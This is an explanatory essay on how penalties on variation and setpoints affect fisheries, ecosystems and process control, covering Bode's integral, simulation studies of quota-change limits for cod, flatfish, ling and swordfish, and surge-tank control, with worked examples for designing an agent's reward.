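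Because of the shape of the growth curve, fluctuations also reduce average growth. A stock that stays at 50 grows by 12.5 tonnes a year, but one that alternates between 40 and 60 grows by only 12. A standard deviation of 10 therefore removes the half-tonne margin between the maximum growth and the quota. With the weather just described, average growth can't cover a quota of 12 at any average stock, so the fishery will eventually fail even without a single disaster. Fluctuations also reduce the average proportional harvest, but only slightly here, from 12 tonnes to about 11.8. *Coexistence, extinction, and optimal harvesting in discrete-time stochastic population models* (2019) proves that, for growth curves of this shape, harvesting a constant fraction yields strictly less on average in a random environment than in a constant one.

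The example overstates the safety of a proportional harvest because its formula assumes that fish breed well even when very few are left. Some populations shrink once they become sparse, which biologists call a strong Allee effect, and these have a collapse threshold under any harvest rule. Dai (2012) mapped such a threshold in experimental populations and named the sardines off California and Japan in the 1940s and the Canadian cod of the 1990s as likely natural cases. A proportional harvest would still reduce the catch as the population declined, but it couldn't guarantee a recovery.

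### Bode's integral

Any irregular series, such as the size of a stock over a century, can be split into regular waves, some that repeat every two years and some that take decades. Feedback control (a thermostat, an autopilot, a rule that sets the catch from the stock) makes some of those waves smaller. Bode's integral, a general result in control engineering named after Hendrik Bode, shows that feedback control must then make others larger.

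Let ω stand for the frequency of a wave, and let |S(jω)| be the size of that wave with the controller divided by its size without it. (The j marks the imaginary unit, which engineers use to keep track of timing.) A value of 0.5 means that the controller halves the wave, and a value of 2 that it doubles it. For a system that is stable without the controller,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the controller shrinks the waves and positive where it enlarges them, and the two areas must be equal. A controller that halves the waves over one band of frequencies must double them over another band of the same width, or increase them by about 26% over a band three times as wide.

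*Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem* (Chen, 2023) sets out the conditions under which the formula holds. The system must be linear, so that a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large. The system and controller together must be stable, and their combined response must die away quickly enough at high frequencies. If the system would run away without control, the right-hand side is a positive number instead of zero, and it grows with the speed of the runaway. Control then worsens waves more than it reduces them overall, at least on the logarithmic measure.

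Stein (2003), in a lecture to control engineers, compared the conserved quantity to dirt, because digging a ditch in one place leaves a mound in another. He explained that a designer can't spread the mound in a negligibly thin layer over an infinite range of high frequencies. A real machine responds predictably only up to some frequency, so nearly all of the mound has to fit below it. A fishery managed once a year has an even clearer limit. Yearly figures can't contain a wave shorter than two years, so the version of the integral for yearly data stops at one cycle every two years.

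The two harvest rules show this trade-off. Near a stock of 60, the constant quota leaves the fish to recover by themselves, so it can serve as the case without a controller. The 20% harvest adds feedback, which shrinks the slowest fluctuations in the stock to a third of their size under the quota but enlarges the two-year fluctuation by about 12%. The feedback reduces fluctuations with periods longer than roughly ten years and amplifies shorter ones. A manager who switches from the 20% harvest to the constant quota therefore makes the fast fluctuations about a tenth smaller and the slowest ones three times as large.

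Changes in variance across timescales balance only on a logarithmic scale, so shifting variance from one timescale to another can also increase the total substantially. Under the quota, the stock's total variance is about 2.7 times as large.

This has an awkward consequence for designers who hope to avoid the problem by penalising changes in the stock instead of the catch. With the weather described above, the typical change in the stock from one year to the next is about 5.1 tonnes under the quota and 5.4 under the proportional harvest. A penalty on yearly changes in the stock would therefore slightly favour the quota as well. Such a penalty barely registers a swing that takes thirty years, and the thirty-year swings are the ones that carry the stock below 40. (In the earlier example of alternating good and poor years, a steady stock required a variable catch, but there the agent could match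 its catch to the growth of the same year. Here it sets the catch before it knows the weather.)

### Three ecosystems with smoothed variation

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) asked whether something similar happens in ecosystems that can collapse. They define the safe operating space as the range of conditions, such as harvest rates or pollution levels, within which an ecosystem is unlikely to cross a known threshold into a worse state. They took three established models and had an imaginary manager reduce variation over two to four years, the timescale of business plans and elections. The manager used a weighted average of past years to correct either the random shocks or a variable such as the catch.

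One of the models is based on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus from human activity feeds algae and builds up in the lake's sediment. Below an input of 1.47 grams per square metre per year, the water stays clear. Between 1.47 and 1.84, phosphorus cycles between sediment and water. Above 1.84, the lake switches to a stable state with turbid water and algal blooms. The imaginary manager runs a sewage plant and makes small, brief changes in its discharge to counter recent shocks.

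Smoothing reduced variation in water quality at periods shorter than about six years and increased it at longer ones. The lake then left its clear state at a lower phosphorus input than without smoothing. The long-run input was the same in each comparison, so the manager had changed only the timing of the pollution.

The harvested population has two stable stock levels, one high and one low, and the fleet normally takes a fixed proportion of the fish. As this harvest rate rises, the high stable level moves closer to an unstable point, until the two meet and the population falls to the low level. In one version, the manager directly smoothed the environmental shocks. Short-term variation in the harvest fell, long-term variation rose, and the population collapsed at a lower harvest rate. Carpenter and colleagues also tried the reverse, making the shocks less correlated from year to year, which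 increased short-term variation.

In the other version, the manager left the environment alone and steadied the total catch, which is close to what a penalty on changes in the catch encourages. The population again collapsed at a lower harvest rate. This is consistent with the example of the stock of 60, because smoothing a proportional catch moves it part of the way towards a constant quota.

The rangeland model describes a dry savanna where grass competes with woody plants, and heavy grazing by cattle can tip the land into woodland with no grass. The manager steadied the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. Grass declined gradually as the manager added cattle without smoothing, but with smoothing it collapsed at a lower number of cattle. When the manager instead reduced slow variation and accepted more quick variation, grass stayed plentiful at all the cattle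 numbers tested.

Slow variation is more dangerous than fast variation of the same size because it puts bad years next to each other. With the same quota of 12 and a stock of 60, the stock never falls below 52 if losses of 8 tonnes alternate with gains of 8. Three losses of 8 in a row take it to about 37, which is too low to recover.

In the lake and rangeland models, the manager does harm even though it smooths the condition of the ecosystem rather than a catch. So moving a penalty from the agent's action to the system's state wouldn't remove the problem. The timescale of the penalty also matters.

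### Warnings and lessons that disappear

This worry predates these simulations. In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) argued that managers who respond to problems with more and more control leave ecosystems less able to absorb shocks. They proposed a "Golden Rule" under which managers keep "critical types and ranges of natural variation". *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (National Academies, 1996) includes a chapter that applies the same argument to fixed rules for constant yields of fish, wood, water or cattle. The chapter claims that systems under such rules gradually lose resilience and then break down suddenly, in disturbances they could once have absorbed.

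Carpenter and colleagues add that a manager who actively cancels the variation in a quantity can no longer use that variation as a warning of trouble. As an ecosystem approaches a threshold, it recovers more slowly from each shock, so its variance rises steeply and slow fluctuations come to dominate. Dai found this slowing, and a loss of resilience, in the experimental populations before they collapsed.

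A steady catch is less misleading if the manager also surveys the stock. Under a constant quota, the catch reveals nothing about the stock, but the stock still fluctuates, and a good survey could detect its slower recovery. An agent that observes only its catch and the penalty can't detect this. Some real fisheries have collapsed after apparently steady catches. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates* describes an analysis by Mullon and colleagues of 1,519 series of landings over fifty years, of which 366 ended in collapse. In one of three typical patterns, landings fell suddenly to zero after years of apparent stability. This pattern fits the worked example, but it doesn't show that steady catches caused the collapses. Fleets can also keep landings level by fishing harder, and the number of collapses doesn't show how many stable fisheries stayed healthy.

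Managers also learn less about a stock when catches are held steady. To find out how it responds to heavy or light fishing, they need to see it under both, and natural variation already supplies some of that contrast. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the precautionary principle suppresses the same information when it confines action to what has worked before. The harm can also extend beyond managers. In the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, farmers adapted their irrigation closely to a few valuable crops and the usual swings in weather and prices. The standardised system made the groundwater salty and brought the region near a critical threshold.

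### How far the result extends

Bode's integral does not prove any of this for ecosystems, because they are not linear. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems. They rely on simulations of three models, which they describe as a limited family, and they chose each model because it can collapse. In a stock without a nearby threshold, a larger slow swing may only reduce the yield somewhat.

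In some populations, even the direction of the effect may change. Jonzén, Ripa and Lundberg (2002), in *A theory of stochastic harvesting in stochastic environments*, showed that the effect of variable harvesting depends on whether good and bad years cluster and whether the population overshoots when it corrects itself. In a fast-breeding species, for example, a surplus of 10 tonnes one year might lead to a shortfall of 5 the next. Taking an extra 20% of the surplus would increase that shortfall to 7, so a constant quota would keep the stock steadier. *Increasing environmental fluctuations can dampen variability of endogenously cycling populations* finds that moderate environmental variation reduces the swings in a model population that naturally cycles between high and low numbers.

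The harvest model that most resembles a real fishery has a further weakness, because smoothing the catch also slightly raised the average harvest, and heavier fishing would cause collapse by itself. Carpenter and colleagues report both effects. Their other version, in which the manager smooths the shocks, avoids this problem and gives the same result, but they concede that in many ecosystems nobody can smooth the shocks.

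The simulations also compare smoothed and unsmoothed management at the same harvest rate or pollution level, and show that smoothing shrinks the safe range. A manager who knows this could smooth the catch and fish less, like the one who takes a quota of 8 instead of 12. If the manager also knows roughly where the threshold lies, choosing between a steadier income and a larger catch is an ordinary trade-off.

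That knowledge is often poor. *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space* (Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, 2018) modelled a fishery where the manager controls fishing effort through fees and effort responds with a delay. Imposing the maximum fee from the start looked cautious but could lead the stock through a dangerous low, and switching the fee on at the right moment was safer. Errors in the manager's knowledge could shrink the safe operating space even under an optimal strategy, although in some cases they enlarged it by making the manager more careful. *Knowledge infrastructure and safe operating spaces in social-ecological systems* (Anderies, Mathias and Janssen) found a small safe region that doesn't depend on the type of policy and a larger one that is available only under the right policy. Neither paper tests smoothing directly, but both cast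 doubt on whether a simple rule, for steadiness or for variation, will be safe everywhere.

Independent evidence supports proportional harvesting more strongly than it supports the wider claim about variance. *Modelling parameter uncertainty reveals bushmeat yields versus survival trade-offs* compared quotas with proportional hunting of duikers, small African antelopes, when the modeller is unsure of their numbers and breeding rate. For a given average yield, more populations survived under proportional hunting. Hunters took fewer animals in years when numbers were low, and fewer from populations that were small or slow to grow. The proportional policy with the highest yield still drove some populations extinct.

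Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, projected North Sea cod from 2030 to 2100 under constant catches and constant harvest rates, combined with different assumptions about warming and breeding. They note that constant catches can take an excessive share of a small stock. But across 40,000 combinations, no strategy of either kind was fully robust. Reducing the catch as the stock shrinks gives some protection against bad luck, but much less if cod no longer breed well.

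The most variable catch is not necessarily the best. Hilker and Liz (2020) place harvest rules on a scale that runs from a constant quota, through proportional harvesting, to threshold harvesting, which takes everything above a fixed stock and nothing below it. Gatto and Rinaldi (1975), in *Mean Value and Variability of Fish Catches in Fluctuating Environments*, showed mathematically that the threshold rule should give a higher average catch than constant fishing effort, which takes a roughly constant proportion of the stock.

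A laboratory experiment in *Harvested populations are more variable only in more variable environments* had the opposite result. Taking 40% of the adults each week gave a larger and steadier yield than taking all adults above a threshold. The estimated yield was 8,366 under the proportional rule and 6,469 under the threshold rule, with standard deviations of 32% and 98% of the mean. The experiment tested only one proportion and one threshold, so another threshold might have done better.

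Nobody appears to have run the decisive field experiment, which would smooth the catch in some wild stocks, let it vary in others with the same average harvest, and continue long enough to compare how many collapse. Because the harm takes decades to appear, the closest substitute is the record of fisheries whose management plans limit how much the quota may change each year.

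## What do limits on yearly quota changes do to fish stocks?

Many commercial fisheries have a total allowable catch (TAC), the most that all boats together may land from a stock in a year. Scientists estimate the size of the stock and recommend the amount the fleet would catch at a target rate of fishing. The recommendation can jump from year to year because breeding success varies and the estimates are uncertain. Kell, Pastoors and colleagues (2005) note in *Evaluation of multiple management objectives for Northeast Atlantic flatfish stocks* that the fishing industry has repeatedly said it has difficulty adjusting to such swings.

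Some management plans therefore limit how much the TAC can change each year. Under a 15% limit, scientists calculate next year's TAC as usual. Managers adopt it if it is within 15% of the current TAC; otherwise, they move the current TAC 15% towards it. This works like a volatility penalty that is zero for changes up to 15% and infinite for larger ones.

### How long a large cut takes

If a quota can fall by at most a fraction a each year, the lowest possible quota after n years is (1 − a)ⁿ times the original. Halving a quota takes at least about seven years under a 10% limit, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, and about three years under a 20% limit, since 0.8³ is about 0.51.

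Whether the stock survives until the quota has fallen far enough depends on how many fish are left. The example fishery yields 12 tonnes a year from a stock of 60. The manager wants to catch 20% of the stock each year, but a limit restricts how fast the quota can fall. Disease then kills part of the stock. The table shows how small the remaining stock can be and still survive. In the last column, the manager catches 12 tonnes a year for two more years before noticing the loss.

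| Largest yearly cut | Collapse below, if cuts start at once (tonnes) | Collapse below, if cuts start two years late (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Any size | no such point | 14 |
| 20% | 15 | 22 |
| 10% | 21 | 26 |
| None (constant quota) | 40 | 40 |

Even a 10% limit on yearly quota changes is far safer than a constant quota, which fails once the stock can no longer replace 12 tonnes a year. But a two-year delay does about as much damage as tightening the limit from 20% to 10%.

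### Testing a rule on a simulated stock

Unlike the manager in this example, real managers don't know exactly how many fish there are, so fisheries scientists test rules with a method called management strategy evaluation, which the International Whaling Commission pioneered. A computer program tracks a "true" stock that the simulated manager never sees. Each simulated year, the program generates imperfect data like those from surveys and landings, estimates the stock from them, applies the quota rule and removes the resulting catch from the true stock. After many runs, each covering several simulated decades, researchers compare the rules by their effects on the true stock.

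Kell and colleagues used this method for the European Commission on seven stocks of plaice and sole, from the Irish Sea to the Skagerrak. They simulated 30 years with no limit and with limits of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on yearly quota increases and decreases. They also varied the target fishing rate and the relationship between the number of adults and the number of young.

Limits of 20% to 40% had little effect on yields or stocks. Real flatfish quotas had usually changed by about 10–20% a year, so a looser limit would seldom have applied. The 10% limit, however, delayed necessary cuts where quotas were too high at the start, and the spawning stock (the fish old enough to breed) shrank in the meantime. It could also cause slow cycles in the stock. The quota changed little from year to year but could still vary widely over decades. Carpenter and colleagues likewise found that smoothing their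 model ecosystems reduced fast variation but increased slow variation.

Much of the cycling came from delays in management. When Kell and colleagues set the fishing rate directly, without stock estimates or quotas, the stocks they examined settled quickly, and only the 10% limit left some oscillation. They argue that the main cause is that managers act on old data and then wait years to see the effect, and that capping quota changes doesn't address this. Better surveys wouldn't fully solve the problem, because even with perfect knowledge of the stock, some simulated stocks could crash at fishing rates that would be considered safe under standard forecasts.

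### Eight roundfish stocks

A follow-up, *An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks* (Kell, Pilling and colleagues, 2006), gave less reassuring results. It applied the same four limits to eight stocks of cod, haddock, saithe, whiting and hake, with 100 runs of 30 years for each treatment. (ICES, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, gives governments scientific advice on these stocks.) This time, the 10% and 20% limits both generally affected whether managers could reach their targets, but the effects differed greatly between stocks.

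The most striking result was for North Sea saithe, which settled at its target with no limit or with limits of 20% or more, but eventually collapsed under the 10% limit. The quota began low, and for years the 10% limit stopped it from rising as fast as the stock. This left more fish in the sea than managers had planned, so a shorter simulation could have made the strictest limit look the safest. But the quota kept rising, and when chance variation in breeding later reduced the stock, the limit stopped managers from cutting the quota quickly enough.

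North Sea cod collapsed with or without a limit. The chance that its spawning stock was above the danger threshold fell to 20% in the long term, and limits only delayed the decline. Limits had little effect on hake because its quota seldom changed enough for them to apply. Tagging studies have since suggested that hake grow faster than the model assumed, so this result may not hold. North Sea haddock occasionally produce a very large number of young, and managers under a strict limit couldn't raise the quota in time to take advantage of them. The fleet lost some catch as a result, but the stock was more likely to stay above its danger threshold in the medium term. Stricter limits led to lower catches from the two Baltic cod stocks.

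Kell and colleagues conclude that nobody could have predicted these results from the limit alone, because the results also depended on the biology of the species, the state of the stock and the delays in management. Managers could take up to five years to respond to a change in the stock. If halving the quota under a 10% limit then takes seven more years, the full cut comes about twelve years after the stock changes.

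They recommend changing catches faster when a stock is low or declining than when it is high or growing. Limiting increases leaves extra fish in the sea as a reserve, but the whole fishery can be lost if cuts are limited. However, they tested only limits that were equal in both directions, and they warn that unequal limits would need separate evaluation. Both studies assume that the fleet obeys the quota and reports its catch honestly. Real fleets sometimes discard fish or land them illegally, so the simulations probably understate the risk.

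### High quotas for cod and plentiful ling

Two later evaluations show how much the starting point matters. González-Troncoso, Urtizberea and colleagues (2015), in *Results of the 3M Cod MSE*, studied cod in Division 3M, an area managed by the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO). The spawning stock was above its danger threshold, but the fishing rate was more than three times the target. If the stock had stayed the same size, yearly quota cuts of 20% would have taken about six years to bring the rate down to the target.

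Researchers ran 24 scenarios that combined different assumptions about breeding and natural deaths with different quota rules, all under a 20% limit on yearly quota changes. None met all the safety objectives between 2016 and 2020, though most did by the end of 2025. The researchers attributed the delay to the combination of high initial catches and the limit, and expected that meeting the objectives would take even longer under a limit of 10% or 15%.

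Compared with a scenario without the limit, the limit led to higher catches until 2020 but about half the catch in 2024 and 2025. It also delayed the point at which the risk of falling below the danger threshold reached an acceptable level, from 2021 to 2023.

When harvest rules calculated the quota from an estimate of the stock, the 20% limit on yearly changes overrode the result about 64% of the time. González-Troncoso and colleagues remark that they seemed to be testing the limit more than the harvest rules. In such a fishery, the rule meant to match the quota to the stock has little influence, because the limit sets the quota most of the time.

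New Zealand ling began in much better condition. *Management strategy evaluation of New Zealand ling stocks* (Mormede, 2024), a draft report funded by the fishing industry, simulated three stocks for 50 years, with a new quota every three years. All three started well above the target, which was a spawning stock at 40% of its unfished size. The results below use the report's standard assumptions about natural deaths and breeding.

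| Ling stock | Latest assessment (% of unfished size) | Final stock with a 20% limit (%) | Final stock without a limit (%) | Mean catch with a 20% limit (tonnes) | Mean catch without a limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatham Rise | 56 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 5,923 | 6,137 |
| Sub-Antarctic | 66 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 15,037 | 15,606 |
| West coast, South Island | 55 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 3,587 | 3,655 |

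The limit reduced the mean catch by 2–4% and hardly affected the final stock. It mainly slowed quota increases. On the Chatham Rise, the first new quota was 3,885 tonnes with the limit and 7,367 without it. Assumptions about natural deaths had a much larger effect on the final west coast stock, which varied between 37% and 47% of its unfished size depending on the assumption used. No stock fell below 20% in any scenario. Mormede attributes the small effect of the limit to the stocks' good condition, so the result is weak evidence about how the limit would affect a depleted stock.

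### Lifting the limit when a stock is low

Suspending the limit when the stock is low can keep quotas steady in good times without blocking an urgent cut. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas considered such a rule for North Atlantic swordfish. Its *North Atlantic Swordfish MSE* (2023) describes two versions of a procedure that estimates the stock from catches and an index of abundance. Both limited changes in the total allowable catch to 25% every three years, but the second removed the limit on cuts whenever the estimated stock was below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

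A limit of 25% every three years allows quota cuts of only about 9% a year. The exemption removes most of the danger, as long as the stock estimate is right. But if the procedure overestimates a shrinking stock, the limit stays in place when managers need to cut the quota faster.

An assessment had found the stock healthy in 2020, so, as with the ling, the exemption could hardly have improved safety in the simulations. Under all seven final options, including both versions, the stock had at least a 97% chance of never falling below its danger threshold in 30 years.

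ICCAT postponed its decision from 2023 to 2024 because of what NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, called an unexpected delay in finalising the scientific advice. ICCAT (2024) still presented the version with the exemption that October, but according to ICCAT's *NSWO MSE*, it wasn't among the four options put forward for the final choice. The Commission adopted a procedure called MCC11 ("Mostly Constant Catch with 11 levels") instead.

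MCC11 has no limit on changes. It compares the average abundance index over the latest three years with the average for 2017–2019 (ICCAT, 2025). While the ratio of the two is between 0.75 and 1.15, the TAC stays at about 9,530 tonnes. Above that range, the TAC rises in steps to as much as 1.85 times that amount. Below the range, it drops to three quarters of that amount, or to half if the ratio is below 0.5.

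The deadband in MCC11 therefore applies to the stock index, and a severe decline in the index triggers a large cut in the TAC. The first TAC under the procedure is 14,769 tonnes. If the index fell to less than half its 2017–2019 level, the next TAC would be about 4,760 tonnes, a single cut of 68%. With a limit of 25% every three years, the same reduction would take four cuts, the last nine years after the first.

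Nobody can yet judge how MCC11 performs in practice. Its first TAC, for 2025 to 2027, is 12% higher than the previous one, which NOAA Fisheries' *ICCAT 2023 Meeting Outcomes and 2024 Outlook* (2024) gives as 13,200 tonnes. Scientists will run the procedure again in 2027, and ICCAT requires a review by 2030. Catches have also been well below the allocated amounts for many years, so changing the TAC may not change how much the fleet catches.

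### When changing the quota has a price

A limit rules out every change beyond a certain size. If the real concern is the cost of adjustment, such as idle boats or new equipment, a manager could count that cost and still make a large change when the benefit is greater. *Optimal management of a stochastically varying population when policy adjustment is costly* (Boettiger, Bode and colleagues, 2015) calculates how a profit-maximising manager should set quotas for a randomly varying fish population when changing the quota costs money.

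The best policy depended on the form of the adjustment cost. A cost that rises with the square of the change, like the squared penalty described earlier, favours several small cuts over one large one. If every change costs the same fee, five cuts of 2 tonnes cost five times as much as one cut of 10. The manager then has a reason to leave the quota alone for years and make a large change when the mismatch becomes too expensive. Boettiger and colleagues found that some forms of cost make policy vary more over time, although people often assume that adjustment costs make it steadier.

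They also found that ignoring real adjustment costs consistently did more economic harm than allowing for costs that don't exist. This is a good argument for including a volatility penalty when changing the quota probably costs something. It doesn't support a strict limit, because the manager in their model still weighs that cost against all future profit from the fish. Their comparison also measures profit, not the risk of collapse.

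Boettiger's (2011) research notebook entry, *optimal control costs to policy shifts*, suggests that a penalty on change might drive a population to extinction. It used a cost proportional to the size of the change. The computed policy at first followed the policy that was best without this cost, then stopped adjusting and set the harvest to its maximum, which wiped out the population. Boettiger was unsure whether he had set up the problem correctly, so the result is weak evidence.

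### What makes a limit harmless

A limit is least likely to do harm when the stock is well above the level where breeding suffers, the current quota is close to what the stock can support, and the limit is looser than the changes managers normally need. The ling stocks easily met the first condition. For cod in Division 3M, the quota was not close to what the stock could support. A 20% limit that had hardly mattered for flatfish delayed the cod's recovery by about two years, so a percentage that is safe for one fishery may not be safe for another.

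When stock estimates are wrong, a limit can help or harm. If a survey overestimates the stock by 30% one year and gets it right the next, a limit prevents a needless rise followed by a needless cut. This is part of the case for steady quotas, and Kell and colleagues saw no general need to change flatfish quotas rapidly after each new assessment. An error that persists is more dangerous. If the estimates stay too high for five years while the stock declines, managers start cutting quotas late, and the limit then delays the full cut further.

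A test that leaves out these errors can make a rule look safer than it is. Mormede first tried a shortcut that updated the simulated stock each year without estimating it again from new data. For west coast ling, the shortcut gave a long-term stock of about 46% of its unfished size, compared with 41% in the full evaluation of the same quota rule.

It also matters whether the limit is tighter on rises or on cuts, and managers don't always follow the advice to allow faster cuts. For Indian Ocean swordfish, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) allows the quota to rise by up to 15% at a time but to fall by only 10%. One full rise followed by one full cut leaves the quota 3.5% higher than before. If noisy estimates repeatedly pushed the quota to both limits in turn, it would drift upwards even with no change in the stock. The IOTC wants the procedure that sets the quota to give a 60% chance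 of the spawning stock reaching its target by 2034–2038.

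## What goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for staying near a setpoint?

The plan for Indian Ocean swordfish includes a target for the spawning stock, and a setpoint penalty would put such a target into an agent's reward. Factories widely use setpoints for temperatures, pressures and liquid levels, and they usually work well. A buffer tank is an exception, because holding its level steady defeats its purpose.

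### A tank that is meant to fill and empty

Chemical plants put buffer tanks, also called surge tanks, between two stages of a process so that an irregular flow from the first doesn't disturb the second. Suppose a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres receives 8 cubic metres of liquid in one hour, 12 in the next, then 8 again. An agent that holds the level fixed must release whatever comes in, so the outflow also swings between 8 and 12, and the tank does nothing to smooth it. An agent that releases a constant 10 cubic metres an hour gives the next stage a steady supply, while the level falls by 0.2 metres in the first hour, rises by 0.2 in the second and falls by 0.2 in the third.

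In this case, the second agent does the job and the first does not, yet a penalty for letting the level deviate from its setpoint gives the first agent a perfect score. The second agent gets a perfect score when the penalty is on volatility in the outflow instead.

Praderio (2010), in *Tuning Averaging Level Control Systems*, writes that level control can have "two entirely opposite objectives". One is to keep the level at its setpoint, however much the valve has to move. The other, which process engineers call averaging level control, is to move the valve as little as possible while the level stays within its alarm limits. The first, tight level control, is more common, and some equipment needs it, such as a type of boiler in which the liquid level drives the flow. For surge vessels, however, the trade magazine Chemical Processing calls it "counterproductive". According to *Utilize Process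 Capacity and Controller Tuning to Attenuate Process Variability* (2017), a controller's settings can make a 10,000-gallon tank smooth the flow no better than a 100-gallon one.

If a designer includes both penalties in the hope of a compromise, the result can depend on the unit used to measure the level. With a constant outflow, the level is on average 0.05 metres from its midpoint. With a constant level, the outflow changes by 4 cubic metres an hour every hour. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the level is in metres, the agent loses 0.05 points an hour with a constant outflow and 4 with a constant level, so it lets the tank absorb the swings in inflow, as it should. If the level is in centimetres, the agent loses 5 points an hour with a constant outflow and still only 4 with a constant level, so it does better by passing every swing on to the outflow.

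Rewarding a steady outflow isn't enough either. If the inflow stays at 12 and the agent keeps releasing 10, a tank with one metre of headroom overflows after five hours. The level therefore needs limits, but not a single correct value. *Systematic Tuning of PI Averaging Level Control for Recycle Systems*, by Gupta, Srivastava and Kaistha, describes a typical arrangement in which the tank is normally half full, with alarms at 25% and 75%. Engineers tune the controller so that the worst disturbance they expect brings the level just to an alarm.

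Gupta and colleagues report that operators usually prefer a tank level that returns to its setpoint after each disturbance. Suppose the inflow rises permanently from 8 to 12, and 5 cubic metres build up in the tank before the outflow catches up. To bring the level back down, the outflow has to overshoot 12 until the extra 5 cubic metres are gone. This overshoot disturbs the next tank in the line, which adds an overshoot of its own. In a simulated line of five tanks, with each controller tuned as if its tank stood alone, the overshoot from the last tank reached 70%. More careful tuning kept it to 20%.

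Gupta and colleagues also compared the two kinds of controller in a simulated plant with three distillation columns. Returning levels to their setpoints reduced the standard deviation of the flow from 0.443 to 0.346 when disturbances were fast, but increased it from 1.359 to 1.559 when they were slow. Carpenter and colleagues found the same exchange of fast variation for slow in their model ecosystems, though the effect was much milder in the simulated plant. On these figures, it isn't unreasonable for an operator to prefer a fixed level in a plant where most disturbances are fast.

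Changes in a resource's level can also have benefits that the objective leaves out. *Model-Based Control of Water Treatment with Pumped Water Storage* (2024) compares two ways to run a drinking-water system with two tanks. The simple controller fills and empties them in a cycle between fixed limits. This regular turnover keeps the chlorine in the storage tank from falling too low, although the controller receives no information about chlorine. A predictive controller, which chose its actions to minimise short-term costs, cut carbon dioxide emissions from 61.4 to 53.8 tonnes. But because it didn't follow the fixed cycle, the designers had to add a chlorine target to its cost function so that it would bring in fresh water. An agent rewarded for a constant level would need a similar addition, which its designer might not think of until the water quality had already declined.

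### A target that was right once

A setpoint can also be correct when the designer chooses it and wrong later. The earlier fish stock grows by 0.5N(1 − N/100) tonnes a year and gives its highest yield, 12.5 tonnes, at a stock of 50. The designer rewards the catch and subtracts w for every tonne between the stock and a setpoint of 50. As long as conditions stay the same, the penalty does no harm at any value of w, because the setpoint is also the best stock level.

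Now suppose pollution reduces the stock the water can support from 100 tonnes to 60. The highest yield is now 7.5 tonnes a year, at a stock of 30. At a stock of 50, the fish grow by only 4.2 tonnes a year. Letting the stock fall by a tonne from there would add about a third of a tonne to the yearly catch, so any weight above one third keeps the agent at 50, where the fleet catches 44% less than it could. If the water could support only 45 tonnes, the stock could not be kept at the setpoint. At any weight above one half, the agent's best long-run plan would be to stop fishing and leave the stock at 45, although the fishery could yield 5.6 tonnes a year.

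No test under the original conditions would reveal the problem, because an agent with a weight of 0.1 and one with a weight of 10 would both settle at 50 and catch 12.5 tonnes. The designer would have no reason to prefer the smaller weight.

Holding a tank at a fixed level limits how well it can smooth a changing inflow, as Rosander, Isaksson and colleagues show in *Practical Control of Surge Tanks Suffering from Frequent Inlet Flow Upsets*. They worked on a tank in a factory owned by the chemicals company Perstorp, where the inflow changes so often that the usual methods struggled to smooth it. They began with a controller that plans for the worst future inflow and only has to keep the level between empty and full. With no target level, it kept the tank nearly full when the inflow was high and nearly empty when the inflow was low. This makes sense because an inflow at its maximum can only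 fall, and a full tank then has twice as much liquid to make up the shortfall as a tank held at half full.

Rosander and colleagues then built a simpler controller whose setpoint follows the inflow, so that when the inflow is at 70% of its range, the setpoint is a tank 70% full. They simulated it on the factory's inflow record for the first 21 weeks of 2011 and compared it with a standard controller with a fixed setpoint. They searched for the standard controller's best settings using those same 21 weeks of data, which an engineer would not have had in advance, but it still did about 50% worse at smoothing the outflow. The difference would presumably be smaller in a plant with rare disturbances, where a fixed-setpoint controller has time to recover.

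Rosander and colleagues also considered an even simpler controller, which just releases more when the tank is fuller. It smoothed the flow almost as well by one of their two measures, but the tank level never reaches the controller's nominal setpoint. They worried that operators would conclude the controller was broken and disconnect it.

Updating the setpoint automatically creates another problem if the new value comes from the variable's own past. Suppose the target for a fish stock is its average over the previous five years, and the stock shrinks by 3 tonnes every year. The target falls at the same rate, so the stock is always 9 tonnes below it, and the yearly penalty is the same whether the stock has lost 15 tonnes or 60. The factory's setpoint avoids this because it follows the inflow, which determines what level is useful and which the controller can't influence.

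### Errors that cost more in one direction

Most setpoint penalties are symmetric, so a degree too warm costs as much as a degree too cold. That is often wrong. On a hot day, a room below its setpoint is uncomfortable and has also wasted electricity, whereas a room above it is merely uncomfortable. (The difference is far more serious in blood-glucose control, where a very low level can kill quickly.)

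Suppose each degree below the setpoint really costs 3 points an hour and each degree above it costs 1. The agent can choose an average temperature, but weather and people coming and going make the room vary around it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the room is too cold a fraction p of the time, raising the average slightly saves 3 points per degree during that fraction and costs 1 point per degree the rest of the time. The best average is where the two balance:

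3p = 1 − p, so p = 1/4.

When cold errors are weighted m times as heavily as warm ones, the room should be too cold a fraction 1/(1 + m) of the time. At a weight of 3, the agent should aim about 0.34 °C above the setpoint. A symmetric penalty makes it aim at the setpoint, where it loses about 0.80 points an hour under the true objective instead of 0.64.

The designer can also overcorrect. With a weight of 12 instead of 3, the agent aims 0.71 °C too high and the true cost is about 0.78. Making the weight four times too large is therefore nearly as bad as ignoring the asymmetry.

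*Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (Nweye and Nagy, 2024) describes an agent that controlled the cooling of a simulated house in Austin, Texas. The simulator, CityLearn, is built for testing programs that manage energy in buildings. The agent trained on 13 days of June 2018 weather and was tested on the remaining 17. Its penalty was the distance from the setpoint, multiplied by a weight m when the house was too cold, and Nweye and Nagy tried several values of m. Total discomfort in the table counts being too hot and too cold equally.

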